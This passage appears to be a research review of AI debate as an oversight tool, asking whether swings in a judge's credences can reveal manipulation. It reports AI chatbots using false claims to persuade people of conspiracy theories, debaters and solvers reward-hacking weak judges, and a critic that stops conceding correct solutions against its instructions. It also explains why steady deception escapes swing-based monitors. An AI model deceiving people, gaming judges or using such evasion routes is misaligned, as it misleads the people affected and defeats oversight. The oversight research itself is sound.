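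Moore and colleagues then built a simulated listener, which stores a probability for the statement and a few related beliefs, such as whether short videos reduce attention span. A language model splits each message into separate claims. Each claim raises or lowers the odds of the beliefs it concerns, by an amount that depends on its relevance and style. When a language model rated how human the transcripts seemed, this listener scored 81 out of 100 and real people scored 80. Ordinary language models playing the listener scored about 64. They also changed their beliefs more when the persuader just repeated that the statement was true or false than when GPT-5 argued the point.

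The simulated listener is still a credulous judge. It gives claims full weight even though the persuader chose them, and its belief falls back only if the persuader says something that hurts their own case. An overseer who used it to estimate how much honest debates normally move people's beliefs would probably expect too few reversals.

### Second-by-second ratings of televised debates

Political scientists have long recorded audience reactions at much finer intervals. Viewers of a televised debate turn a dial or press buttons as they watch, and researchers plot the average reaction second by second. Moore and colleagues treat this method as a forerunner of theirs, but note that it doesn't record how strongly viewers believe any particular claim.

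That makes it useless for the movement test, since probability theory doesn't limit how often a person can like one speech and dislike the next. A viewer who supports candidate A might turn the dial to 80 whenever A speaks and 20 whenever B speaks. If these readings were treated as credences, each change of speaker would produce a movement of 0.36, which is more than an ideal judge's expected movement over a whole debate. Yet the viewer may never have wavered about which candidate is right.

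Dials could still help an overseer who already had the judge's credences. If a credence fell by 0.3 during a long speech, the dial might show which sentence caused the drop.

The agreement ratings in PersuasionTrace have a milder form of the same problem. Someone can be quite certain that social media make people slightly stupid and give a rating of 60. The martingale property doesn't strictly apply to such a rating, so the average shift of 0.23 is only suggestive.

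### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Belief in a conspiracy theory is closer to a probability, because the conspiracy either happened or it didn't. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people who believed such a theory to describe it and give their evidence. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds, in about eight minutes. On a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), belief fell 16.8 points more than in a control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second.

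Those figures were published in the original paper, about which *Science* later issued a warning. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had found that they applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that the public dataset contained stray rows. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026 and still report a reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the result in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

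The 2024 study had no chatbot arguing for a conspiracy theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues added one in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). They recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a theory, with beliefs between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for or against it. Automated fact-checks rated 91% of the theories false, so a chatbot arguing for one was usually promoting a falsehood.

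| Chatbot | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

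GPT-5.2 was an exception. It usually argued against the theory even when the researchers told it to argue in favor, and belief fell by 14 points.

Without a rule requiring accuracy, GPT-4o changed people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about the same amount whether it argued for or against the theory. The rule cut the effect of arguing for a theory by roughly two-thirds, partly because in 15% of those conversations GPT-4o no longer tried to persuade people of the theory and often ended up arguing against it.

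The persuasion didn't depend on lies, though. In the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points with the unguarded GPT-4o and 11.5 points with the standard version. A chatbot can present true but suggestive facts and leave out whatever explains them, just as the debater quoted the captain's reassurance but left out the later confession.

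Participants were no better at noticing manipulation. In the first experiment, those misled by a chatbot arguing for the conspiracy theory rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5) than other participants rated the arguments against the theory (3.84). They also found their chatbot less adversarial.

In the first experiment, honest conversations more often produced large shifts in belief, while misleading ones more often produced small shifts. Of the people whose chatbot argued against the theory, 16% moved at least 40 points toward the chatbot's position, compared with 7% of those whose chatbot argued for the theory. If the two groups had been the same size and an overseer had flagged every shift of at least 40 points, about 70% of the people flagged would have been talked out of a theory that was probably false.

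### Persuasion by volume

The political persuasion experiments suggest why deception and honest argument shift people's beliefs in such similar ways. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 people in Britain about 707 political issues. They randomly assigned persuasion strategies to the models, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values.

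The most persuasive strategy was to supply a lot of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Appeals to moral values moved opinions less than the simple instruction did.

When models made more claims, the claims were often less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The errors may have been a by-product rather than the cause of persuasion. After controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate ones added to persuasion. Telling one model to make things up also did not make it more persuasive, but that test was weak because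 the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

A second method bears more directly on AI debaters because, like training a debater to win, it selects arguments for how much they persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict how far a reply would move the listener, then had the persuader generate at least twelve replies and send the one with the highest prediction. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and their claims slightly less accurate.

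Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether AI systems persuade better because they write more. AI systems beat elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply, and the debaters wrote 54. The researchers then gave the debaters extra coaching and made an AI system write at human length and speed. Under these conditions, the AI and the debaters were equally persuasive.

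Length limits may therefore give a debate judge some protection. Michael and colleagues allowed debaters 750 characters a turn, or roughly 130 words, which is less than half of what the unrestricted AI systems wrote. But in PersuasionTrace, GPT-5 still shifted people's ratings substantially with messages of no more than 300 characters.

If each claim people hear does make them slightly more confident in the side that made it, their beliefs will swing like the credulous judge's when both debaters make many claims, whether the claims are true or false.

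### How long persuasion lasts

In the 2025 political experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. A person whose rating rose by 10 points would typically have lost about 6 of them by then. Ideal reasoners wouldn't show this predictable reversal on average, but people forget arguments even when nobody is trying to deceive them.

The reductions in conspiracy belief lasted better. In the first 2024 experiment, Costello and colleagues found no significant change between the end of the conversation and follow-ups ten days and two months later. The two studies differ in too many ways to show that persuasion lasts when the claims are true. The conspiracy study was about facts and the other was mostly about policy, and the conspiracy chatbot responded to evidence that each person had supplied.

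A fair comparison would follow up with people whom a chatbot had persuaded of a false conspiracy theory. For ethical reasons, Costello and colleagues corrected the false claims before those participants left. So nobody knows whether an overseer could expose deception by asking judges for their credence again a month after the debate.

### Deception without a swing

The conspiracy experiments can be used to roughly compare honest persuasion with successful deception on the measure the conjecture relies on. The table below shows the ratings as credences, for a person whose credence changes by the average amount. The first row begins at 0.80, roughly where believers in the 2024 study started. The other rows begin at 0.55, the average for the uncertain participants in the first 2026 experiment.

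| Conversation | Credence in the theory | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A believer hears the case against | 0.80, 0.63 | 0.03 | −0.07 | 0.10 |
| An uncertain person hears the case against | 0.55, 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| An uncertain person hears the case for | 0.55, 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| The same person then hears a correction | 0.55, 0.69, 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

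Excess movement is highest for the chatbot that used good reasons to move a believer from confidence into doubt. It is lowest for the chatbot that used a misleading argument to make an uncertain person more confident in a theory that was probably false.

Debate judges usually start out uncertain, so the third row is the relevant one. Asking for more credences might not expose the deception either. If the same person's credence had risen evenly from 0.55 to 0.69 over four messages, total movement would have been only 0.005 and excess movement −0.03.

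This is the main counterexample to the conjecture. A successful deception can shift someone's belief steadily in one direction and leave it there. The 2026 study didn't record beliefs during the conversations, so some participants may have wavered, but the deception didn't require it.

One participant was initially 49% confident that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour. Confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation, in which another copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. Movement over the two conversations was 1.04, more than four times what would be expected of an ideal judge starting at 0.5. More than three-quarters of that movement came from the honest rebuttal.

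In the first experiment, corrections lowered belief by 19.2 points and left people 5.8 points below where they had started. In the experiment with newer models, Costello and colleagues gave the correction to everyone, including people who had heard the case against the theory. It reversed the effect of the misleading conversations but preserved the effect of the honest ones. So true and false persuasion did leave different trajectories, with false persuasion producing the swing, but only after a correction had undone the deception. An overseer who looked for swings would therefore miss the lies that an opponent had not already exposed.

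An opposing debater would also find it harder to produce such a reversal. Before the correction, participants read a notice that the chatbot might have used false or fabricated information. The second chatbot also had the full transcript and the first chatbot's instructions. A debate judge gets no such warning about false information, and the debater who lied can respond to the correction.

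## Do AI judges update on information or on pressure?

Researchers often use AI models as judges because the models are cheap. They can ask a model for its belief after every step of an argument, and they can return the same model to the same point and try something different. They have therefore tested the martingale property more often on AI models than on human debate judges.

### Moving too little

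He, Qiu and colleagues developed one such test in *Martingale Score*. They record a credence before and after each step of reasoning and fit a straight line:

change in credence = M × (credence before) + constant.

The slope, M, is the Martingale Score, and it is zero for an ideal reasoner. Suppose M is 0.1 and a model with a credence of 0.5 doesn't change it on average. A model at 0.7 then moves to 0.72 on average, and a model at 0.3 moves to 0.28. Each becomes more confident in the answer it already favoured, which He, Qiu and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

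The score is closely related to excess movement. For one step from p to p′, excess movement is (1 − 2p)(p′ − p). Averaging this over many steps gives

average excess movement = (1 − 2 × average credence) × (average change) − 2M × (variance of credence before).

The first term is zero if credences average 0.5 or have no overall drift. A positive score then means too little movement and a negative score means too much, so large swings tend to make the score negative. The credulous judge who heard two evenly matched debaters and alternated between 0.50 and 0.75 scores −2. If the same judge hears only consultants, half of them arguing for each answer, it scores about +0.17.

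He, Qiu and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. They forecast events, considered opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments, and predicted whether a conference would accept a paper. Each model did this with three prompts: one with no special instructions, one with an instruction to think critically, and one with an instruction to defend its existing belief. The six models and three prompts give 18 settings for each combination of topic and format.

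| Topic | Average score, step-by-step reasoning | Significantly positive | Average score, debate | Significantly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.037 | 15 of 18 | −0.010 | 0 of 18 |
| Opinions | 0.102 | 18 of 18 | 0.072 | 4 of 18 |
| Paper review | 0.057 | 15 of 18 | 0.143 | 11 of 18 |

With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The instruction to think critically made little difference. Each score is for a single step, so entrenchment can build up over several steps. With a score of 0.1, a credence of 0.60 would reach about 0.66 after five steps.

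The debate results are less clear. He, Qiu and colleagues conclude that debate reduces entrenchment overall, but in paper review the average score was higher for debate. The debate scores are also much less precise. A debate score of 0.13 was not significant, while a step-by-step score of 0.012 was. Forecasting debates had no significant scores, but because of this imprecision, that is weak evidence that judges' beliefs followed the martingale property there.

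The credences came from GPT-4o, not from the models that were reasoning or debating. GPT-4o read each transcript and gave its own probability after each step. In the debates, it was in effect the judge, so these scores are among the few measurements of how an AI judge's beliefs change during a debate.

The prompt showed GPT-4o all the steps at once, with instructions to consider only those up to each point. If later steps influenced its earlier answers, that alone could produce a positive score. Suppose the evidence leaves an honest observer at 0.5 until the last step, which settles the question. An observer who has already seen that step might report 0.6 before a yes and 0.4 before a no. Higher credences would then come before rises and lower ones before falls, even without entrenchment. Credences from other AI models and two human raters correlated well with GPT-4o's, but that doesn't rule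 out this problem if they all saw the whole transcript.

Settings with scores further from zero had larger squared errors on forecasts. Always answering 50% gives an error of 0.25. With step-by-step reasoning, a score of zero corresponded to an error slightly below that, and a score of 0.04 to an error above it. He, Qiu and colleagues did not establish the same link for paper review. They also ignored the score's sign, so the correlation suggests that violating the martingale property is associated with larger errors, but does not show that entrenchment is worse than swinging.

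Newer models may be less entrenched when they reason for longer. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) measures how often models test a guess with examples that fit it instead of examples that could refute it. Recent models with longer reasoning did this less and solved more problems. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark in which new facts can overturn earlier conclusions, found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task, though turning on extended reasoning reduced the bias.

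### Moving too much

In a different kind of task, newer models made the opposite error. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose experiments in chemistry and biology, see the results, and choose again. Another model read their reasoning and estimated the probability they gave to each ingredient or condition being part of the best combination.

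Martingale Scores were negative and excess movement was positive at every step, whether the models saw the real chemical names or a disguised version of the problem. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as after later ones. The models gave new data too much weight relative to their earlier beliefs.

Measurement error could have produced the same signs, so Akke and colleagues checked their correction on a simulated ideal reasoner. Random error alone gave this reasoner a score of −0.035 and excess movement of 0.024 per step. After the correction, neither figure differed significantly from zero, but the real models still overreacted.

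Whether a model updates its beliefs too much or too little may therefore depend on whether it is receiving new data or only thinking. A debate involves both, so a judge might overreact to a new quotation and then become entrenched during a long argument about what it means. The two errors could cancel out when averaged over the whole debate.

### Following the majority

Panels of AI judges test the effect of pressure more directly. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) asked seven models from different companies whether each of 600 short computer programs was correct, and checked the answers by running the programs. The models voted alone, then saw each other's votes and short extracts of each other's reasoning, and voted again. This resembles a jury discussion more than a debate between assigned opponents.

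Of the 270 verdict changes made when the judge had been shown a majority, 96.3% went toward that majority. Accuracy hardly changed, rising from 91.8% to 92.4% on the 291 programs that Shu could follow through every round.

The majority was usually right, so even an ideal judge would often move toward it. Shu therefore repeated the second vote with different information. The results below cover 280 programs.

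| What judges saw before voting again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| First vote, for comparison | 43% |
| A request to take a second look | 84% |
| Random votes with standard justifications | 78% |
| The other judges' real votes | 90% |
| The other judges' real votes and reasoning | 94% |

Most of the agreement appeared when judges looked again without seeing anyone else's vote. Seeing the other judges' reasoning as well as their votes added only about four points over seeing the votes alone. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that discussion makes AI judges less reliable because models with a dominant tone win the others over. That may happen, but it can't explain much of the agreement here, since most of it appeared without judges reading each other's reasoning.

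When the votes were random, and so contained no information about the program, 89.5% of changes in verdict still went toward the displayed majority. The judges had no way of knowing the votes were random, and an ideal judge who believed they were real might have followed them too. The control therefore shows that changes of verdict can be worthless as evidence, but it doesn't prove that the judges reasoned badly from what they had been told.

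Votes would give an overseer few swings to examine, because judges changed 11.8% of their verdicts in the first round of discussion but only 0.7% in the second and 0.1% in the third. At the start, 16 of the panel's 24 wrong decisions had at least one dissenter, but by the end all 22 wrong decisions were unanimous. An overseer looking for instability would therefore have been most reassured at the end, when no dissent remained to point to the panel's mistakes.

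These figures come mostly from easy cases. Shu dropped a program whenever any judge failed to give a readable verdict, which removed almost half of the programs in the first round of discussion. Of the dropped programs, 31% had split the panel four to three, compared with 4% of those that remained. One model was involved in most of the failures, but the same pattern appeared when that model was excluded.

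Like human forecasters, the judges differed greatly in how easily they changed their verdicts. On the same programs, one judge changed 0.7% of its verdicts and another changed 26.1%. The judges' ranking by this rate was almost identical when the votes were random.

### Challenging a judge after the verdict

*Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested what happens when someone disputes an AI judge's decision. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each chose the better of two chatbot answers for 100 prompts. They changed only 2 of the 200 decisions when asked the same question again, and none when asked neutrally to reconsider.

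The researchers then challenged the judge by arguing for whichever answer it had rejected. Some challenges just expressed doubt, some claimed that outside experts disagreed, and some gave reasons. Judges reversed 49% of their decisions overall and 74% when the challenge appealed to experts.

The judges also gave confidence ratings, which averaged 89% before the challenges and 82% afterwards. If we treat these as credences, a typical reversal lowers the judge's credence in its original choice from 0.89 to 0.18. That is a movement of 0.50, about five times the most total movement an ideal judge starting at 0.89 should expect. An ideal judge would fall that far at most 13% of the time, so the movement test would easily detect this kind of pressure.

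On the prompts with human ratings, 64% of the judges' reversals moved away from the answer people preferred. Judges were less likely to reverse a correct choice (45%) than an incorrect one (54%), but most of their initial choices were correct, so most reversals made the decision worse.

Every challenge in this experiment favoured the answer the judge had rejected, so the results can't show whether judges moved toward the challenger's choice or away from their own. Dutta and Moharir ran a second version in which the favoured answer didn't depend on the judge's original choice. Judges reversed 19.4% of their decisions but chose the favoured answer 49.4% of the time, slightly less often than after a neutral request (51.3%).

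A challenge made judges change their minds but did not steer them toward the answer it supported, possibly because the models treated any challenge as a sign that they had made a mistake. An overseer would find excess movement but no speaker-following. People in the theft experiment reacted somewhat similarly when an irrelevant clue pulled their beliefs back toward 0.5.

Repeated challenges produced swings. In a sequence of 59 cases, judges first met doubt, then an appeal to experts, then reasons.

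| After | Verdict differs from the original |
|---|---|
| Doubt | 10% |
| Appeal to experts | 39% |
| Reasons | 19% |

Judges changed their verdict at least once in 27 of the cases, and in 16 of those they ended with their original choice. This is the clearest evidence that pressure can make AI judges go back and forth. But it covers only two models, both well behind current ones, and nobody defended the original decision. In a debate, an opponent could answer the claim about experts before the judge decided.

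### AI judges in debates

Carro and colleagues gave AI judges debates on the same scientific topics as their human judges, whose accuracy improved.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

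Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma-3-4B, a small open-source model, were statistically significant. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so a debate could correct few wrong answers and could change more right answers to wrong ones. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks.

To reduce this advantage, they also told judges to adopt a true or false general belief about the topic. The next table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.

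| Format | Given a true belief | Given a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| Consultancy | 92% → 75% | 11% → 21% |

After hearing both sides, the judges moved slightly further toward the belief they had been given. After hearing one side, both groups moved toward 50% accuracy, the result of always following a consultant who is right half the time. The same model could therefore look stubborn after a debate but gullible after hearing only one side. Debate didn't entrench all the judges, though, as Gemini 2.5 Pro judges given a false belief improved from 4% to 20% accuracy.

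The judges had instructions to respond from the assigned perspective but to revise it if they found strong enough reasons in the debate, so some of their apparent stubbornness may come from following those instructions.

In another experiment, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed the debate before answering a third time. Accuracy among judges given a true belief rose from 91% to 97% after the debate, then fell to 85% after the discussion. Among those given a false belief, it fell from 11% to 4%, then rose to 15%. Both groups moved toward the beliefs they were given after the debate and away from them after the discussion.

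Conformity explains much of the second change. Judges in the minority changed their answer in 25% of cases, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. Minority judges were somewhat more likely to abandon the right answer when given the true belief than to adopt it when given the false one. Mixing models and personas reversed that pattern, and discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%. A reversal after discussion can therefore result from either conformity or useful correction, depending on the panel.

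### Debaters who both expect to win

An overseer might hope to learn more from the debaters' own beliefs, since the debaters know the subject better than the judge. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) asked ten models in 60 policy debates to privately estimate their chance of winning after each of three speeches.

Exactly one side can win, so the two debaters' estimates of their own chances of winning should add up to about 100%. On average, each debater's estimate rose from 72.9% to 83.3%, bringing the total to almost 167%. In 61.7% of debates, both debaters finished above 75%. Even when debaters faced a copy of themselves and were told in the prompt that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average estimate rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

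This drift is predictable but contains no swing. A debater whose estimates followed the averages for different models would have a total movement of about 0.005 while uncertainty fell by 0.058, so the movement test would find too little movement. Assigning a model a side seems to work like giving it a belief, in that the model grows more confident in it despite hearing the case against it.

Prasad and Nguyen compare the models with human college debaters, who expected to win 65% of the time on average. The humans' estimates had a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with 8 for the models' opening estimates. Expecting to win is different from believing an answer is true, and the models are now old, but their estimates were clearly no substitute for a judge's credence.

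### Training models to stop drifting

If models violate the martingale property, developers could try to train them not to. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while seeing their previous answers. Those answers added no outside information, so the probabilities should not have drifted on average. The researchers calculated the probabilities directly from the models' outputs, without needing another model to estimate them.

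On one question, the average probabilities given by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The researchers found two ways to reduce this drift, one of which was to start with a few answers that the model had given independently. On a set of common-sense questions, starting with five such answers raised the accuracy of repeated answering from 50% to 78%, the same accuracy as asking each question once.

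The other was to train the model so that its early probabilities matched the average of its later ones. This greatly reduced drift in both models tested, including on question sets not used in training. Kim and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a small enough mismatch between early and later predictions guarantees that the model approximately satisfies the martingale property.

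Accuracy stayed about the same, and calibration often improved, but less drift did not always mean better calibration. Bayesian reasoning requires the martingale property, but the property does not guarantee good probabilities. A judge who reported 0.5 after every speech would satisfy it perfectly while learning nothing. The training removed drift caused by a model's own answers, but nobody has shown that it would stop a judge from drifting toward a persuasive debater.

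### What carries over to human judges

The tests apply to any judge who reports credences, and some of the errors people and AI models make look similar. Akke and colleagues cite evidence that language models drawing cards overreact to weak signals, as people do. The steady rise in confidence among the freelancers who researched an AI's answer resembles the entrenchment that He, Qiu and colleagues describe.

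The size and even the direction of an effect may not carry over from one judge to another. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, people gained more from debates than most of the AI judges, partly because they knew less at the start. Liu and colleagues note that AI judges can favour an answer because of its position, but some favour the first answer and others the second. A correction for one model's position bias could therefore make a human judge more biased.

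*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used an AI judge for debates on subjective questions and warns that such a judge may not reproduce human judgment where prior beliefs matter. This is a serious problem for studying manipulation, because exploiting a judge's existing beliefs is one of the easiest ways to mislead them.

AI judges are still useful for isolating causes. A researcher can give the same judge every version of a speech, because it won't remember the other versions. With human judges, each version needs a different group, and differences between people hide small effects. Experiments on AI judges could therefore identify which kinds of pressure to test on people, but only the human tests can show whether that pressure affects people's beliefs.

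## Could overseers use belief swings as a warning sign?

An overseer with records from a few hundred debates could use belief swings to audit a debate protocol or a particular debater, but a swing in a single debate is weak evidence of anything.

### Setting up the test

Overseers can control how judges read a debate and when judges report their beliefs, but can't insert rhetoric to see its effect, as an experimenter can. A usable test has five parts.

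1. Both debaters write each round's speeches at the same time, and the judge reads them one after the other in random order. This separates the effect of speaking last from the effect of what the debater wrote.
2. The judge reports a credence before the first speech and after every speech. A computer later picks one report at random and pays the judge for it under a proper scoring rule, so honesty pays throughout the debate. The debaters never see the reports.
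3. A few extra speeches contain no argument. Judges know that a computer inserts these at random, so an empty speech doesn't suggest that the debater has run out of evidence.
4. The judge reports a credence again a week later, without having looked anything up. An ideal judge's credence would not change on average over that week.
5. A second group of judges reads the same debates and reports only at the end. If their final credences differ from the first group's, the repeated questions affected the verdicts.

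*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), an experiment with 14 AI judges, shows why the empty speeches matter. Judges accepted answers they had called "definitely incorrect" 36% to 39% of the time when given a plausible explanation, and 10% of the time when given an empty explanation in the same format. Without the empty explanations, the researchers would have attributed every change of mind to the content of the explanations, when about a quarter would have happened anyway.

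In the same experiment, explanations written to persuade were no more effective than ordinary ones. Both kinds made judges about 13 percentage points less likely to reject a wrong answer. So even a well-designed audit may be unable to distinguish a debater who means to mislead from one who is sincerely wrong.

### Which statistic answers which question

| Question | Statistic | What it requires |
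|---|---|---|
| Do judges move toward whoever is speaking? | Average change toward the speaker | A credence after every speech |
| Do judges change their minds more than their gain in certainty justifies? | Excess movement | Several credences per debate |
| Does each speech tend to undo the effect of the last one? | Autocorrelation | Several credences per debate |
| Do changes of mind make judges more accurate? | Movement minus the fall in squared error | Known answers |
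| Does the persuasion wear off? | Average change after the verdict, toward or away from the winner | A later credence |

Augenblick and Rabin expect autocorrelation to work better than excess movement when people overreact to something and correct the mistake in the next period. Judges would do this if a debater's trick fooled them until the opponent exposed it in the next speech.

Overseers can also mix in questions whose answers they already know, as long as the debaters can't tell which ones they are. They could then check whether judges are wrong more often after large swings than in other debates that end with the same confidence. If not, overseers can just ask for a final credence.

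### How many debates it takes

Suppose excess movement averages 0.03 per debate, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across debates. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, an overseer needs about

((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.15 / 0.03)² = 14² = 196 debates.

The assumed standard deviation is realistic. An ideal judge who starts at 0.5 and hears four independent hints, each right three-quarters of the time, would have a standard deviation of about 0.14.

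But this calculation compares the judges with an ideal judge, and real judges probably have some excess movement even when everyone is honest. The overseer could instead compare two debaters, but would need about 392 debates for each to show that one causes 0.03 more excess movement than the other. The number also rises if the same few judges judge all the debates, because some people's beliefs habitually move more than others'. If each judge handles ten debates and differences between judges account for 10% of the variance, the number needed in the first calculation rises from 196 debates to about 372. When comparing two debaters, the overseer can avoid most of this problem by giving every judge debates by both.

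Speaker-following takes fewer debates to detect. For the same ideal judge, the average change toward the speaker has a standard deviation of about 0.10 across debates. Detecting an average change of 0.05 would take about 32 debates.

Overseers can learn little about any one debate from these averages. If excess movement follows a bell curve, a debate by the worse debater would show more of it than a debate by the better one only about 56% of the time.

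### Flagging single debates

Even an ideal judge often shows excess movement. In an example from Augenblick and Rabin, the judge starts at 0.5 and hears two hints that are each right three-quarters of the time. In three cases out of eight, the hints conflict and the judge returns to 0.5, with excess movement of 0.125. With four such hints, excess movement is at least 0.15 in 21% of cases.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 debates involve manipulation, and an overseer flags every debate with excess movement of at least 0.15. The rates below are invented, but the rule flags honest debates, taken together, about as often as it flags debates before the ideal judge.

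| Type of debate | Debates | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, without a major reversal | 600 | 10% | 60 |
| Honest, with a rebuttal that reverses the judge's view | 300 | 40% | 120 |
| Manipulative, and the opponent fights back | 40 | 60% | 24 |
| Manipulative, and the judge is steadily misled | 60 | 10% | 6 |

Of the 210 flagged debates, 30 (14%) involve manipulation. An overseer who picked 210 debates at random would find 21 manipulative ones on average. Two-thirds of the false alarms come from honest rebuttals. The rule also misses 54 of the 60 smooth deceptions. If only 1% of debates involved manipulation and the detection rates stayed the same, 1.5% of the flagged debates would be manipulative.

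An overseer could reasonably use swings in a judge's beliefs to decide which transcripts to read first, but they would be a poor reason to overturn a verdict or punish a debater.

### Penalising swings in training

Training debaters to win without causing excess movement could penalize an honest debater for exposing deception. Suppose developers subtract a penalty for excess movement from the reward of whoever was speaking. A's debater uses a misleading argument to raise the judge's credence from 0.5 to 0.9 in four equal steps, while B's replies have no effect. Movement is 0.04 and uncertainty falls by 0.16, so excess movement is −0.12 and A's debater gets a bonus. Then B's debater finds the page that A's debater left out, and the credence drops to 0.3. The excess movement from that speech is 0.48, so B's debater is penalized.

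Penalizing both debaters equally for belief swings causes a different problem, because it gives them a shared interest in keeping the judge's beliefs steady. The debater arguing for B might let a false claim stand because the penalty for refuting it would outweigh the gain.

Developers could instead discard and rerun any debate with large swings, but then a losing debater would have a reason to cause them.

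### What happens to a judge during training

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied how a judge's reliability changes when a model trains against it. They trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard math problems. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the model also played a critic who argued against the solution. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was its share of the votes, and the critic's was the rest.

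The judge stayed the same throughout, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results. In the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, because it had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a behavior called reward hacking. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
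|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Accuracy staying near its peak matters more than the peak being higher, because overseers who don't know the answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at the right moment.

An alarm based on belief swings probably wouldn't have flagged the baseline judge. During training, it voted for the solver more often, and its written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. It became easier to convince and less careful, much like the credulous judge who hears only a consultant.

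Critics learned to exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic soon won on almost every problem by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but left critics less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them.

The training reward also overrode the model's instructions. In one version of the prompt, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it earned more reward by winning votes away from the solver, and by late in training it rarely conceded. A debater trained with a penalty on swings would probably also act to reduce the penalty, even if its prompt included instructions to be honest.

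The judge in these experiments voted only at the end, so the results can't show whether excess movement rises as a judge becomes less reliable. Researchers could test this by saving copies of the debaters at several points in training and asking the judge for a credence after each speech. Using the share of eight votes as the credence would be too noisy. Near an even split, that share has a random error with a standard deviation of about 0.18, which would add about 0.06 to excess movement per speech. That is twice the effect that the audit of 196 debates is meant to detect over a whole debate.

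Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point to a more direct warning sign in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Without training the debaters, they tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming problems and logic puzzles. Adding a critic made the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two.

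In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judges did less checking when a critic was present. One of these judges did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but an overseer who can read an AI judge's reasoning could look for this loss of independent checking even when the judge's belief never swings.

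### An extra round after a swing

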